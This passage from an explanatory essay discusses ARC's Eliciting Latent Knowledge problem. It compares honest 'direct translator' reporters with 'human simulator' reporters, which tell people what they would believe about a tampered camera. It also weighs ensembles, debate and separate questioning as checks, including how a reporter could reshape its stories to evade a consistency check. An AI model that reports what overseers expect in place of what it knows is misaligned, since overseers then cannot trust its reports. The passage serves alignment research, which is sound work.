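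| Answer for plans with the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody has tampered with the camera | 49% | About 25% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 1% | About 25% |
| Chance of both | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |
| Chance of both if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The human simulator uses the predictor's information that the diamond will appear safe about half the time, and it divides this half between the two explanations. It therefore almost never reports both explanations together, although its separate figures for each suggest that they should occur together more often. Another reporter could point this out to the judge. Finding the pattern requires many scenes, because each of the simulator's answers would look reasonable in a single scene.

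A reporter could preempt this objection by changing some of its stories so that tampering and a safe diamond coincided more often, while leaving its predictions about the footage unchanged. Christiano and colleagues describe such a strategy and think it might take less computation than direct translation, but they leave open the possibility that some consistency check gives direct translation a large advantage.

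The debate proposal relies on a similar advantage in speed. Human simulators would have to prepare for hypothetical questions, answer objections and agree on a false account. But even if each task made simulation ten times slower, it would be only 1,000 times slower overall. This would make no practical difference for a predictor whose direct translator is 10²⁰ times larger than a human simulator. The reporters might also all learn nearly the same model of human belief, and then several would be no better than one.

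Questioning reporters separately might be more effective than having them debate. In complexity theory, a weak checker can verify more kinds of claim by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither can see what the other was asked. Christiano and colleagues note that two cooperating witnesses of this kind are much more useful to the checker than two competing ones. However, human simulators can give matching answers without communicating, because each reports what a person would believe. The checker would need questions for which such answers were hard to keep consistent.

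Debate could also improve the judge rather than the reporters. AI assistants might argue about what happened in a scene and point out tampering that people had missed, which would produce better training labels. In the prize results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) counters that a reporter could learn to simulate a person who has this help. The rival rule would then be to report what people would conclude after the best assisted investigation. That rule is right more often than an unaided person, and it might be too slow or complex for training to find. But ARC wants an argument that training would not find it, and none of the entries supplied one.

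### Worst cases and typical models

Christiano and colleagues develop ARC's counterexamples in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible predictor for which the method would fail. The breaker's case can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, but the predictor must clearly have the relevant information, and the reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question. One such case is enough to reject the method, so the counterexamples do not measure how often reporters fail.

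They chose this standard because they fear a method that works on current systems could fail soon after AI systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to replace it. Testing methods on paper is also much faster than running experiments. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution.

A typical model may be easier to get honest answers from than the breaker's. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalise to honest answers, since the predictor already models the scene. A real network might represent "the diamond is in the vault" in a form that a small head can read, which would make translation much simpler than simulating a person. Mallen and colleagues' experiments on "quirky" models support this to some extent, although people knew all the answers in those experiments.

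The reply changes what an ensemble has to achieve. If direct translation is fairly easy to learn, several varied reporters have a good chance of including a translator, and the veto may work well. If translation is extremely complex compared with simulation, adding more reporters of the same kind will not help. Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features is also about typical models, and a breaker could describe a model with many.

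Christiano and colleagues think the ensemble, together with their other methods, could plausibly work in practice when the main difficulty is translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. They think it will almost certainly fail for large models that use learned optimisation, where the model itself runs a search or trains a smaller model as part of making a prediction. The information about the diamond might then exist only inside that smaller model. A reporter would need to find it and solve the translation problem again, and every reporter in the ensemble might instead predict what a person would say, because that is easier.

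Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains such an ensemble of reporters and gives each one a veto. The closest tests since 2025 are those of ACE and of Canavan and colleagues' probe ensembles, but neither measured how often at least one member of a varied group detects a problem that the rest miss. An experimenter could measure this on the existing datasets of tampered measurements, where the true outcomes are available for grading. They would train reporters with different penalties and labels, then count the fake successes that at least one reporter flags and the real successes that the ensemble wrongly rejects.
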